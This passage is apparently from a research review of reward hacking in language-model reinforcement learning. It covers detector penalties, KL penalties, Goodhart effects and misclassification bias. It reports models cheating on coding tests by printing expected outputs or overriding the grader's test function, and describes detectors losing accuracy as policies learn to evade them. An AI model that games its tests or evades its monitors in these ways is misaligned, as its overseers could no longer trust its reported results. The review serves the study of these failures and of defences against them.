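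Khalifa and colleagues got the highest true score of any condition, about 0.78, without a penalty. They removed the cheating solutions, fewer than 200 of the 15,599, before fine-tuning, and cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, they fixed the fine-tuning data at 2,000 solutions and varied the share of cheats. The cheating rate of Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 0.19 with 5% cheats, but reached roughly 0.5 with 10% or 20%. The starting checkpoint can therefore matter more than the choice of λ. But cleaning the data can't help when a model finds the loophole during reinforcement learning, as two of the eight models did.

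### Why a penalty of 0.5 can fail elsewhere

A penalty strength (λ) of 0.5 was enough in the arithmetic game, but it had no effect when Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *HACKTRACE*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on competition programming problems with visible tests that it could read but not edit. It could cheat by writing a program that just printed the expected outputs. A detector used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, to score each answer from 0 to 1. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times the detector's score. Twelve hidden tests per problem closely approximated the true score, and another language model labelled the cheats.

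Each penalised arm had 16 seeds. The figures below are averages over the first 120 training steps, measured on problems the model had not trained on.

| λ | Cheats among passing answers | Honest passes per attempt | Honest passes that also pass the hidden tests, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% | 15.6% |

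Honest passes became more common as cheating fell, so the penalty did more than reduce the number of answers that passed. Most of the improvement came between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. On a slightly different set of training problems, 2.4% of passing answers were cheats at λ = 2 and 4.7% were at λ = 10, so there was no sign that raising the penalty further helped.

Different rates of honest success probably explain much of the contrast with the arithmetic game. Under group normalisation, λ must exceed 1 minus the average reward of the other answers to the prompt. If the others average 0.78, the level the true score reached in the game after data cleaning, any λ above 0.22 is enough. If they average 0.27, about the rate of honest passes in the bottom row of the table, λ must exceed 0.73. Jiang and colleagues also included training problems whose visible tests were wrong, so that only a cheat could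 pass them, and on those λ must exceed 1. The experiments differ in other ways too. In particular, Jiang and colleagues told the model in the prompt that printing the expected outputs counted as success. Under a neutral prompt, the model took such shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts.

The length of training also matters. At λ = 1, six pairs of runs continued to step 360. With the detector used in the table, cheating fell to 0% of passing answers over the last 100 steps. With a second detector, which reads the model's activations after asking it whether it answered truthfully, cheating was 39% in the first 120 steps and 51% in the last 100. At λ = 0.5, cheating in the first 120 steps was less common with the second detector, at 53% against 81%. The ranking of detectors may therefore change with the penalty strength.

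### Detectors of differing accuracy

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared detectors but did not compare penalty strengths, since they kept the penalty equal to the reward for a right answer. They trained Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems. The grader ran its tests by calling a function named in the prompt, and a program that defined its own function with that name replaced the grader's version. The true score came from running the original tests.

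Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps without any intervention, it cheated in 79%. Wong, Engels and Nanda compared subtracting a penalty when a detector flagged an answer with discarding the flagged answer so that it didn't influence the update. They ran three seeds per condition.

With a perfect detector, the penalty held cheating at about 0% and discarding held it at 0.9%. In both cases the models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. They then randomly flipped some of the perfect detector's labels to reduce its accuracy to 90% or 70%. They also tried two realistic detectors, a *probe* (a small classifier that reads the model's activations) and a second language model acting as judge.

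Models trained with less accurate detectors tended to solve fewer coding problems. Across runs, the correlation between a detector's accuracy during training and the share of problems the model solved at the end was 0.75 with penalties and 0.83 with discarding. A false alarm teaches the model to avoid sound code if it triggers a penalty, but only wastes an example if the code is discarded. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 4.3.

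Detector accuracy was a poor guide to the amount of cheating. The probe was only 80% accurate during training, yet none of the three runs penalised with it learned to cheat. Runs using the artificial detector with 90% accuracy averaged 15% cheating. The judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85–95% of cheats, and penalising what it flagged still gave some protection, as the earlier arithmetic on recall would suggest. That arithmetic also explains the failure at 90% accuracy. Cheats in those runs earned 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 that a failed program earned for correct formatting. The researchers calculate that raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have lowered the average for cheats to −0.1. The detector may have been good enough for a heavier penalty, but testing that requires more than one penalty strength.

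*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a follow-up using the same model and loophole, tested penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for a right answer. Each run lasted 400 steps, with ten seeds per condition. Light penalties did not reduce cheating at all, and heavier ones suppressed it more often. Runs were less likely to go on to fail when the average penalty in the first 20 steps was a larger fraction of the rest of the reward, with a correlation of −0.65.

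The heaviest setting caused a different failure. A graded penalty, which rose with the detector's score, took some reward from nearly every answer. At double weight, the average loss was close to the whole reward for a correct program, so the model had little to gain by solving problems. In 40% of those runs, the share of correct answers fell to less than half its level before training. Wong and colleagues counted these runs as failures, but an experimenter who counted only cheats could have recorded them as successes.

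The choice of problems affected cheating even without a detector. All ten runs learned to cheat on a problem set where the starting model solved 20%, compared with six of ten on an easier set where it solved 49%. Training the runs on the easier set for another 400 steps hardly changed their cheating rates, so the easier problems had not just delayed the cheating. This fits the explanation based on honest success, because an answer that passes by cheating has a smaller advantage over the other answers when more of them pass honestly.

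### Runs that hold and runs that break out

In *Steering RL Training*, most runs with a detector ended either with almost no cheating or with cheating in 40–60% of answers. The detector with 90% accuracy averaged 15% cheating over three runs, but none of them was close to 15%, because cheating rose sharply in one and stayed low in the other two. Across all detectors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs with discarding and one run with a penalty.

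One failure in three runs is compatible with a failure rate from about 1% to 91%. The study's significance tests don't account for this uncertainty because they average the three seeds before comparing scores problem by problem. A small p-value therefore doesn't mean that new seeds would reproduce the difference.

In the follow-up, discarding with a perfect detector failed in four of the ten new runs, although it had worked in all three original runs. If the true failure rate were 40%, three runs would all succeed about 22% of the time, so the results are consistent. The new runs were also twice as long, which gave cheating more time to emerge. Discarding can fail even when the detector misses nothing, because it removes cheats from the update without discouraging them. It also keeps programs that replace the test function but still solve the problem, and training can make those more common.

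Detector accuracy also fell in the original runs where cheating broke out, by about 16 percentage points between the first ten steps and the last ten. In the other runs it fell slightly or rose. The researchers considered this too few runs to establish whether the fall in accuracy had caused the cheating. With ten seeds, Wong and colleagues compared real detectors with artificial ones whose errors were random, so their accuracy could not fall as the policy changed. The artificial detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. This makes it more plausible that falling accuracy contributes to the failures. Two language-model judges were both about 85% accurate before training, but the models trained against them solved 19.4% and 12.7% of test problems.

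How the penalty enters training can matter as much as its size. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on programming problems with three known loopholes. They prepared detectors before reinforcement learning began and kept them fixed. In some arms they used *reward shaping*, in which the detector changed the reward. Flagged words lost 4 points, and a heavily flagged answer also lost the 4 points for passing. In other arms they added a *direct penalty* to the loss, so the training software could calculate how changing each of the model's parameters would affect the detector's score and adjust them to lower that score directly.

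Reward shaping kept cheating near zero in all three seeds with each of two detectors, and the models solved more held-out problems without cheating than models trained without a detector. Of four direct penalties, one worked in two seeds and failed in the third, and the other three failed in every seed. Two of the four kept cheating low for roughly the first 300 steps, so an experimenter who stopped there would have missed the failures that appeared by step 720.

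With results pooled across detectors, reward shaping succeeded in six of six runs and direct penalties in two of twelve, a gap too large to explain by random seeds. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried reward shaping with a third detector, and stopped training at step 90 because the reward had fallen to zero. Three seeds are too few to distinguish the direct penalties from one another, since comparing two successes in three runs with none in three gives p = 0.40.

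They also tested the detectors on a fixed set of 278 known cheating answers. After reward shaping, the detectors still flagged nearly all of them. After training with a direct penalty, they flagged none at the original threshold in any of the twelve runs, including the two in which cheating stayed low. Counting the detectors' alarms would therefore probably not have distinguished those two runs from the ten that failed.

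Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested each direct penalty at only one coefficient, so their experiment did not compare penalty strengths. They chose each coefficient so that the penalty and the ordinary reward would affect the parameters about equally at the start of training. The four coefficients ranged from 0.008 to 16 because the detectors score on different scales. A different coefficient might have made a direct penalty work more often or fail sooner.

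### Small models and known loopholes

The models in these experiments had 3 to 20 billion parameters, and results differed between model families even at similar sizes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Qwen 3 models learned to cheat there very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for loopholes. The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of cheating and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for cheating, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each cheated in about 35% of cases. When it didn't, GPT-OSS 20B still cheated in about 25% and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. A penalty may therefore look sufficient for one model family only because those models would rarely have cheated without it.

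The researchers also knew the loopholes in advance, which made their detectors better than most engineers could expect theirs to be. The probe in *Steering RL Training* was trained on answers from models that had already cheated in this environment, and it kept working in all three penalised runs. When Wong and colleagues instead trained a probe on general examples of deception, the models learned to cheat in most of the penalised runs.

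The true score can also miss cheating if it depends on a list of known tricks. The arithmetic game avoids this problem because its true score checks the expression itself, regardless of how the model passed the test. Programming testbeds often rely on rules or a limited set of tests. In a separate experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu lowered the detector's score while the model was writing, and their rules then detected no cheating. But a language model that reviewed the answers found some that returned expected outputs without computing them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that the most advanced models pose a harder problem because they have exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in their evaluation environments. Khalifa and colleagues say their testbed covers only overt cheating within a single answer, not cheating that a model conceals over a long series of actions.

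Experiments on small models can't establish how heavy a penalty a larger model would need. A more capable model may need a lower λ to discourage cheating if it solves more problems honestly, or a higher one if it finds cheats that the detector catches less often.

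## Why does a score become less reliable when it is optimised?

The testbeds had deliberate loopholes, but training can separate the proxy score from the true score even when nobody has planted one. To see how, write

proxy score = true score + error

Some answers get high proxy scores because they are good, and others because the evaluator made an error in their favour. Training reinforces both kinds. How much of a gain in score reflects better answers depends on how large the errors can get and which answers they favour.

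### Selection on noise

The mildest case is random error that has nothing to do with the quality of the answer. Assume that the true score and the error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For this case, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive

true gain = proxy gain × Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(error))

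where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the two variances are equal, half of any proxy gain is real.

For example, a policy writes 100 answers to a prompt, and we keep the one with the highest proxy score. If true scores and errors each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that answer has an average proxy score of 3.5 and an average true score of 1.8. With 10,000 answers, the averages are 5.4 and 2.7, so both the shortfall and the true score grow. The average true score is a fixed positive fraction of the proxy score, here one half, so this kind of noise shrinks gains but never reverses them.

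The true score can keep rising while its correlation with the proxy falls, so a correlation check can be misleading. In the example, the correlation is 0.71 over all answers but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the correlation tends to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign" because the true score keeps rising. The paper also covers errors that correlate with the true score. This correlation changes the multiplier, but with normal distributions the multiplier stays positive as long as the proxy and true scores correlate positively to begin with.

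Better measurement is the remedy for noise. Averaging four evaluations with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, which raises the real share of the gain from 50% to 80%. A penalty does not change that share. The same arithmetic applies when an experimenter picks the coefficient with the highest score.

### Rare, enormous errors

Another evaluator might score every answer without error, except for the one in 1,000 that triggers a bug. The bug adds a huge, arbitrary number of points. If true scores again have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the answer with the highest proxy score has the following average true score.

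| Answers to choose from | Average true score of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 |

With 100 answers, there is a 90% chance that none triggers the bug, in which case the best answer wins. With 10,000, about ten trigger it, and the winner is the one that gains the most points from the bug. That answer is no better than one picked at random.

The bug is a simple example of *heavy-tailed* error, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true score and has a sufficiently heavier tail, very strict selection brings the average true score back to where it was before selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same rise and fall with a true score between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law.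 Their rule of thumb is that when the measured and true scores have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the true score also has a fairly heavy tail, selection may not become counterproductive until much later. In one of their examples, this happened only at about one answer in four million.

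The outcome is worse when the largest errors favour the worst answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which the true score falls to its minimum instead of returning to its average. The true score falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, so the tail's thickness alone doesn't determine the damage.

A KL penalty may do little to stop a policy from exploiting rare, enormous reward errors. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain answer once in a million attempts, and a bug gives that answer 1,000 points. A policy that writes it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 10 points on average. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.08, so even at β = 1 the penalty is less than a tenth of a point. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average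 reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, and their true score may be no better than the reference policy's. The proof does not show that training finds such policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence grow together under an ordinary KL penalty, which can still raise the true score.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found no clear sign of them. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers were roughly normally distributed. They searched for high-scoring strings of text, but found only ones so improbable that writing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but a sample of 16,000 would probably miss a bug that one answer in a million triggers. Scores from other kinds of evaluator, such as a program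 that computes a speed-up or a profit, may also have no natural upper limit.

Capping the score removes the heavy tail. A pass-or-fail test gives at most one point per answer, so no single answer can dominate the average. But the models in the programming testbeds still learned to cheat under this kind of reward, because a policy can collect an undeserved point on every problem.

### Answers the evaluator never learned to judge

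A reward model learns from a finite set of answers, and training can lead the policy to write answers unlike any of them. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, past the point where extra length helps. Length can also be misleading within the range the data covers, if long answers were better only because informative answers tend to be long. Padding an answer then raises its proxy score without making it more informative.

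In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a reward model loses on unfamiliar answers. They used a large reward model's score as the true score and trained a smaller reward model, the proxy, on the large model's labels. They called an answer *supported* if each of its tokens could follow the preceding text in the proxy's training data. They then paired each answer the policy wrote during training with the initial policy's answer to the same prompt, and checked whether the two reward models preferred the same one. The models agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on.

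Selection on noise may explain part of that drop. A disproportionate share of the unsupported answers came from late in training, when the policy was producing answers that the proxy overrated.

### Spending what the true score needs

An evaluator can also measure the wrong thing with perfect accuracy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a simulation of diabetes treatment in which the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin. The proxy can measure the cost exactly, but past some point, saving more money harms the patient's health. Similarly, a chatbot can please its users by agreeing with them when that doesn't help them.

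A hypothetical coding agent has four hours per session. A feature takes two hours, a test takes one, and only two tests are worth writing. The true score is features plus tests, but the proxy counts only features. Before training, the agent averages half a feature and one test, and wastes the other two hours. Training on the proxy first uses up the wasted time. The agent reaches 1.5 features and one test, which raises the true score from 1.5 to 2.5. After that, the agent can finish more features only by writing fewer tests. It ends with two features and no tests, and its true score falls to 2.

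*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains such reversals geometrically. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. Each policy is a point, and with finitely many states and actions the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so every reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, moving through the interior of the solid in the proxy's direction raises both. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy, and the true reward may then fall. In the coding example, the angle is 45° and the face is the four-hour limit.

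Each further turn reduces the proxy reward gained per unit of movement and is another point at which the true reward may start to fall. This is why stronger optimisation makes a fall more likely, and why a small angle between the proxy and true rewards makes it less likely.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common reversals are in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states. They varied the strength of optimisation in two ways, one of which was to change the coefficient on a bonus for random behaviour, which is similar to a penalty sweep. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often reversals happen in language models.

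The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop as soon as

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction

In the coding example, the proxy's direction has length 1. The agent gains 1 feature per unit of distance at first, and 0.45 once it starts giving up tests at the four-hour limit. With θ = 45° the threshold is 0.71, so training stops at that limit, where the true score is at its peak of 2.5. If the engineer knew the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would be 0.34 and training would continue, because every true reward within 20° of the proxy would still be rising.

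The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as *any* true reward within the angle would start to fall, even though most of them would have kept rising.

The stopping rule also requires a bound on the angle θ, which takes some measurement of the true reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation turns harmful, and calls for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI for that reason. The stopping rule doesn't refute this argument, because the rule depends on that measurement. An easier option for a team with a trustworthy audit evaluator is to save checkpoints, train past the peak and go back to the best one, provided that passing the peak does no harm in itself.

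### Why a correlation doesn't survive

People choose proxies that look useful, so a definition of reward hacking has to explain how a sensible proxy goes wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the reference policy.

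One of their simulations has a few autonomous cars on a highway among human drivers. The true reward rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate when the autonomous cars drive like people. After training on the proxy, the autonomous cars stopped on the on-ramps, which kept the highway clear and raised the average speed while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never park on an on-ramp, so that behaviour had almost no influence on the original correlation. The correlation weights each behaviour by how often it occurs under the *reference* policy, here human-like driving, and optimisation changes how often each behaviour occurs.

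This suggests keeping the weights from changing too much. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain. With each reward measured in its own standard deviations under the reference policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × D) / r

Here r is the correlation and D is the square root of the *chi-squared divergence*. This divergence is computed by averaging the same probability ratio as in the KL divergence over the trained policy's behaviour, without taking the logarithm, and then subtracting 1. At r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 with D = 1.2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.35. With D = 2, the bound falls to −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any true gain.

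Leaving out the logarithm makes a large difference for rare behaviour. The policy that exploited a one-in-a-million bug had a KL divergence of 0.08 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

The bound also suggests setting the coefficient of a penalty on D to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. That is 0.6 standard deviations at r = 0.8 and 0.31 at r = 0.95, so a less reliable proxy needs a heavier penalty. To use the formula, an engineer must estimate r from true scores for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, which is much easier than getting true scores for behaviour that doesn't exist yet.

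Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in five environments, with five seeds per setting. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
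| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes (grid world) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty did worse than not training at all in every environment. The results in the penalised columns are somewhat optimistic because they use the coefficient that gave the best true reward for each type of penalty. An engineer who couldn't measure the true reward couldn't identify that coefficient.

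The usual KL penalty on actions brought no real improvement over the reference policy in the pandemic and insulin simulations. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalties based on how often the two policies reached each state worked better in these simulations. The choice between the two kinds of penalty matters for an agent that acts over many steps, though not for a chatbot that writes a single answer.

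### The curves of 2022

Human ratings are too expensive to use for tracking the true score across a sweep of training runs, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. Dai and colleagues later adopted the design.

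Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, which writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score, counted from its starting value, fitted two formulas:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The initial gain is steeper when a is larger and wears off sooner when b is larger. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 6. The formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, a divergence of about 10.

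With a = 1 and b = 0.4, chosen here for illustration, the reinforcement-learning formula gives these scores.

| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

With larger proxies, b was smaller, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Lowering b to 0.3 raises the peak in the example from 1.79 to about 3.1. Training the proxies on more labels also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

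Gao and colleagues attributed the falls in the true score mainly to answers outside the proxy's training data, since independent normal noise can't cause such falls. They also warned that the curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate an evaluator, which theirs could not do.

Gao and colleagues trained policies with a range of KL coefficients. A heavier penalty kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same in every arm, so the penalty acted like stopping training earlier. A heavier penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores without improving the answers. Gao and colleagues used a single size of policy and proxy for this sweep, and noted that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

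### Penalising the wrong kind of distance

A KL penalty penalises every departure from the reference policy, whether or not the reward model can score the new answers reliably. Dai and colleagues replaced it with one that depends on the reward model's training data. During training, their algorithm estimates how much reward will follow from each token the policy might generate next. It keeps the estimate if the reward model's training data support the token, and otherwise replaces it with the lowest possible value. The policy can then move far from where it started, provided that it stays among answers the reward model can score reliably.

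With *behaviour-supported regularisation*, the gold score kept rising for proxies of all three sizes tested, while most of the five comparison methods, including a KL penalty, ended in overoptimisation. In further tests with several KL coefficients, the KL-penalised runs began to lose gold score at shorter distances than the new method reached without any loss.

The 2022 finding therefore seems specific to KL penalties, and a penalty that separates familiar answers from unfamiliar ones can improve the curve. The evidence again comes from a gold model, whose judgements are more consistent than people's. The method also can't correct errors on supported answers, where the proxy still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of pairs. If a prompt is too unlike the reward model's training data, there may be no supported answer.

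Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that staying close to a reference policy early on can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model in two stages. The *offline* stage used a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, with β at 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38. In the *online* stage, each of the three resulting models wrote new answers and trained on a proxy score, the average from three small reward models. The true score was accuracy on school mathematics problems. They measured damage by adding up the gap between the proxy and true scores over the online stage, each relative to its starting value, counting only times when the proxy was ahead. The damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

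This is too little evidence to justify lowering β. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeat runs, and three arms in random order would show the same rise one time in six. The KL coefficient in the online stage also increased with β, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages. For most of the online stage the gap was negative, which by their definition means the proxy had grown less than the true score. In the arm with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests that a starting score close to zero made the ratio unstable.

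Sahoo and colleagues' results also cast doubt on their proposed mechanism, in which a high β makes the model's output less varied and so easier to steer into the reward models' blind spots. Measured variety was almost identical in all three arms, and the proof in their appendix implies that variety increases with β. The question still deserves a larger experiment, because the answers a reference policy is most likely to give may not be the ones the evaluator rates highest.

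### When to use a stronger penalty

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't make the evaluator more accurate at any given distance. In the illustration with b = 0.4, no value of β can raise the gold score above 1.79, although improving the evaluator can. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the effect of retraining the proxy on fresh labels during the run. If a and b stay the same after retraining, splitting the path to a divergence of 64 into two equal parts and using a new proxy for the second would raise the final gold score from 1.35 to about 3.6.

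Penalties on a specific fault work differently, because they change what training rewards. If the coding agent loses λ for each of the two useful tests it fails to write, it earns more reward by giving up one feature to write both tests when λ exceeds 0.5. The fully trained agent then finishes one feature and two tests, for a true score of 3. However, the penalty needs an evaluator that can count useful tests, and the agent may learn to write worthless tests that the evaluator counts as useful.

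A heavier KL penalty is appropriate when the current runs end past the peak in gold score. In the table for b = 0.4, a penalty that holds the divergence at 20 instead of 64 raises the gold score from 1.35 to 1.79. An audit score that rises and then falls within each run is a sign that the runs have passed the peak. If the fall is caused by one rare answer with an extremely high reward, capping the reward is safer, because such an answer barely increases the KL penalty.

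A heavy penalty is also the right choice when the reference policy is already acceptable and a failure would do far more harm than a missed improvement. In all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments, a penalty heavy enough to prevent any learning would have worked better than no penalty.

But a growing gap between the proxy and true scores isn't enough to justify a higher β. Noise alone widens the gap even while the answers are still improving, and raising β would then give up real gains.

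## What if the evaluator errs more often in one arm than in the other?

Outside a testbed, an experimenter usually has to count cheating with an imperfect detector. If the detector's recall in an arm is s and its false-alarm rate there is f, then on average

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the cheats that the detector catches, and the second is the honest answers that it flags by mistake.

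Suppose that policies in arm A cheat on 20% of prompts and policies in arm B on 30%. With a recall of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 2% in both arms, the detector measures 19.6% and 28.4%, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to 8.8. When the error rates are equal in both arms, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by s − f, the recall minus the false alarm rate, which is 0.88 here. The gap keeps its direction as long as s is larger than f. With a recall of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 10%, only 4 of the 10 points would remain. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same shrinkage in clinical trials where errors in classifying which patients improved are equally common in both groups.

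False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. If the arms cheat on 1% and 2% of prompts, the same detector flags 2.9% and 3.8%, so the arm that cheats twice as often looks only about 30% worse.

Error rates that differ between arms can reverse the arms' ranking. Suppose the detector's recall is still 0.9 in arm A but only 0.4 in arm B, with a false alarm rate of 2% in both. Arm A again measures 19.6%, while arm B measures 0.4 × 30% + 0.02 × 70%, or 13.4%. B's measured cheating rate is about a third lower than A's, although its true rate is 50% higher (30% compared with 20%).

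Epidemiologists call this *differential misclassification*, and the direction of the bias depends on which group the test is more accurate in. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulates tests with no false alarms and a recall of 97.5% in one group and 92.5% in the other. The odds ratio, the study's measure of the vaccine's effect, was 9% too high when recall was higher in vaccinated people and 4% too low when it was higher in unvaccinated people.

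### How a penalty changes the detector's errors

A penalty favours the cheats that its detector misses, so two arms with different values of λ can differ in the detector's recall as well as in the amount of cheating. *Steering RL Training* also reports that detector accuracy fell in the runs where cheating emerged.

Jiang and colleagues measured a much larger loss using the *AUC*, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen cheat above a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. One detector they used as a penalty, at λ = 10, started with an AUC of 0.96 on the passing answers of the policies it was training. By step 240 its AUC had fallen to 0.14, so it usually scored honest answers higher than cheats. It scored only 5 of 344 cheats at 0.5 or above, while a detector not used in that training still flagged 96% of them.

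Most of those cheats came from a few seeds, so the 95% interval for the later AUC is wide, from 0.08 to 0.78. The loss isn't inevitable, since seven other penalties that Jiang and colleagues tested had AUCs of 0.89 to 1.00 over the same stage of training. But a low count of flags doesn't show whether the detector stayed accurate. A detector kept out of training is safer for counting cheats, provided the experimenter doesn't tune λ on it, but its errors still need checking in each arm.

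An evaluator's error rates can differ between conditions even when no training has taken place. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six language models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then followed up with prompts that applied different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim. The scorer did well overall, with an F1 of 0.916 on 288 responses. (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) But its false-alarm rate was 2.6% under one prompt and 33.3% under another.

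Those two rates rest on only 38 and 21 responses, and the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A direct check on 300 matched cases gives better evidence. According to the automatic scorer, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. With reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that includes zero. The scorer's estimate was therefore 7.0 points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 12.8. The reference labels came from another language model, so the gap measures disagreement between two evaluators, not error against a known truth.

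### Working back to the true rate

If the experimenter knows s and f, she can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews it in terms of sensitivity (recall) and specificity (1 minus the false-alarm rate).

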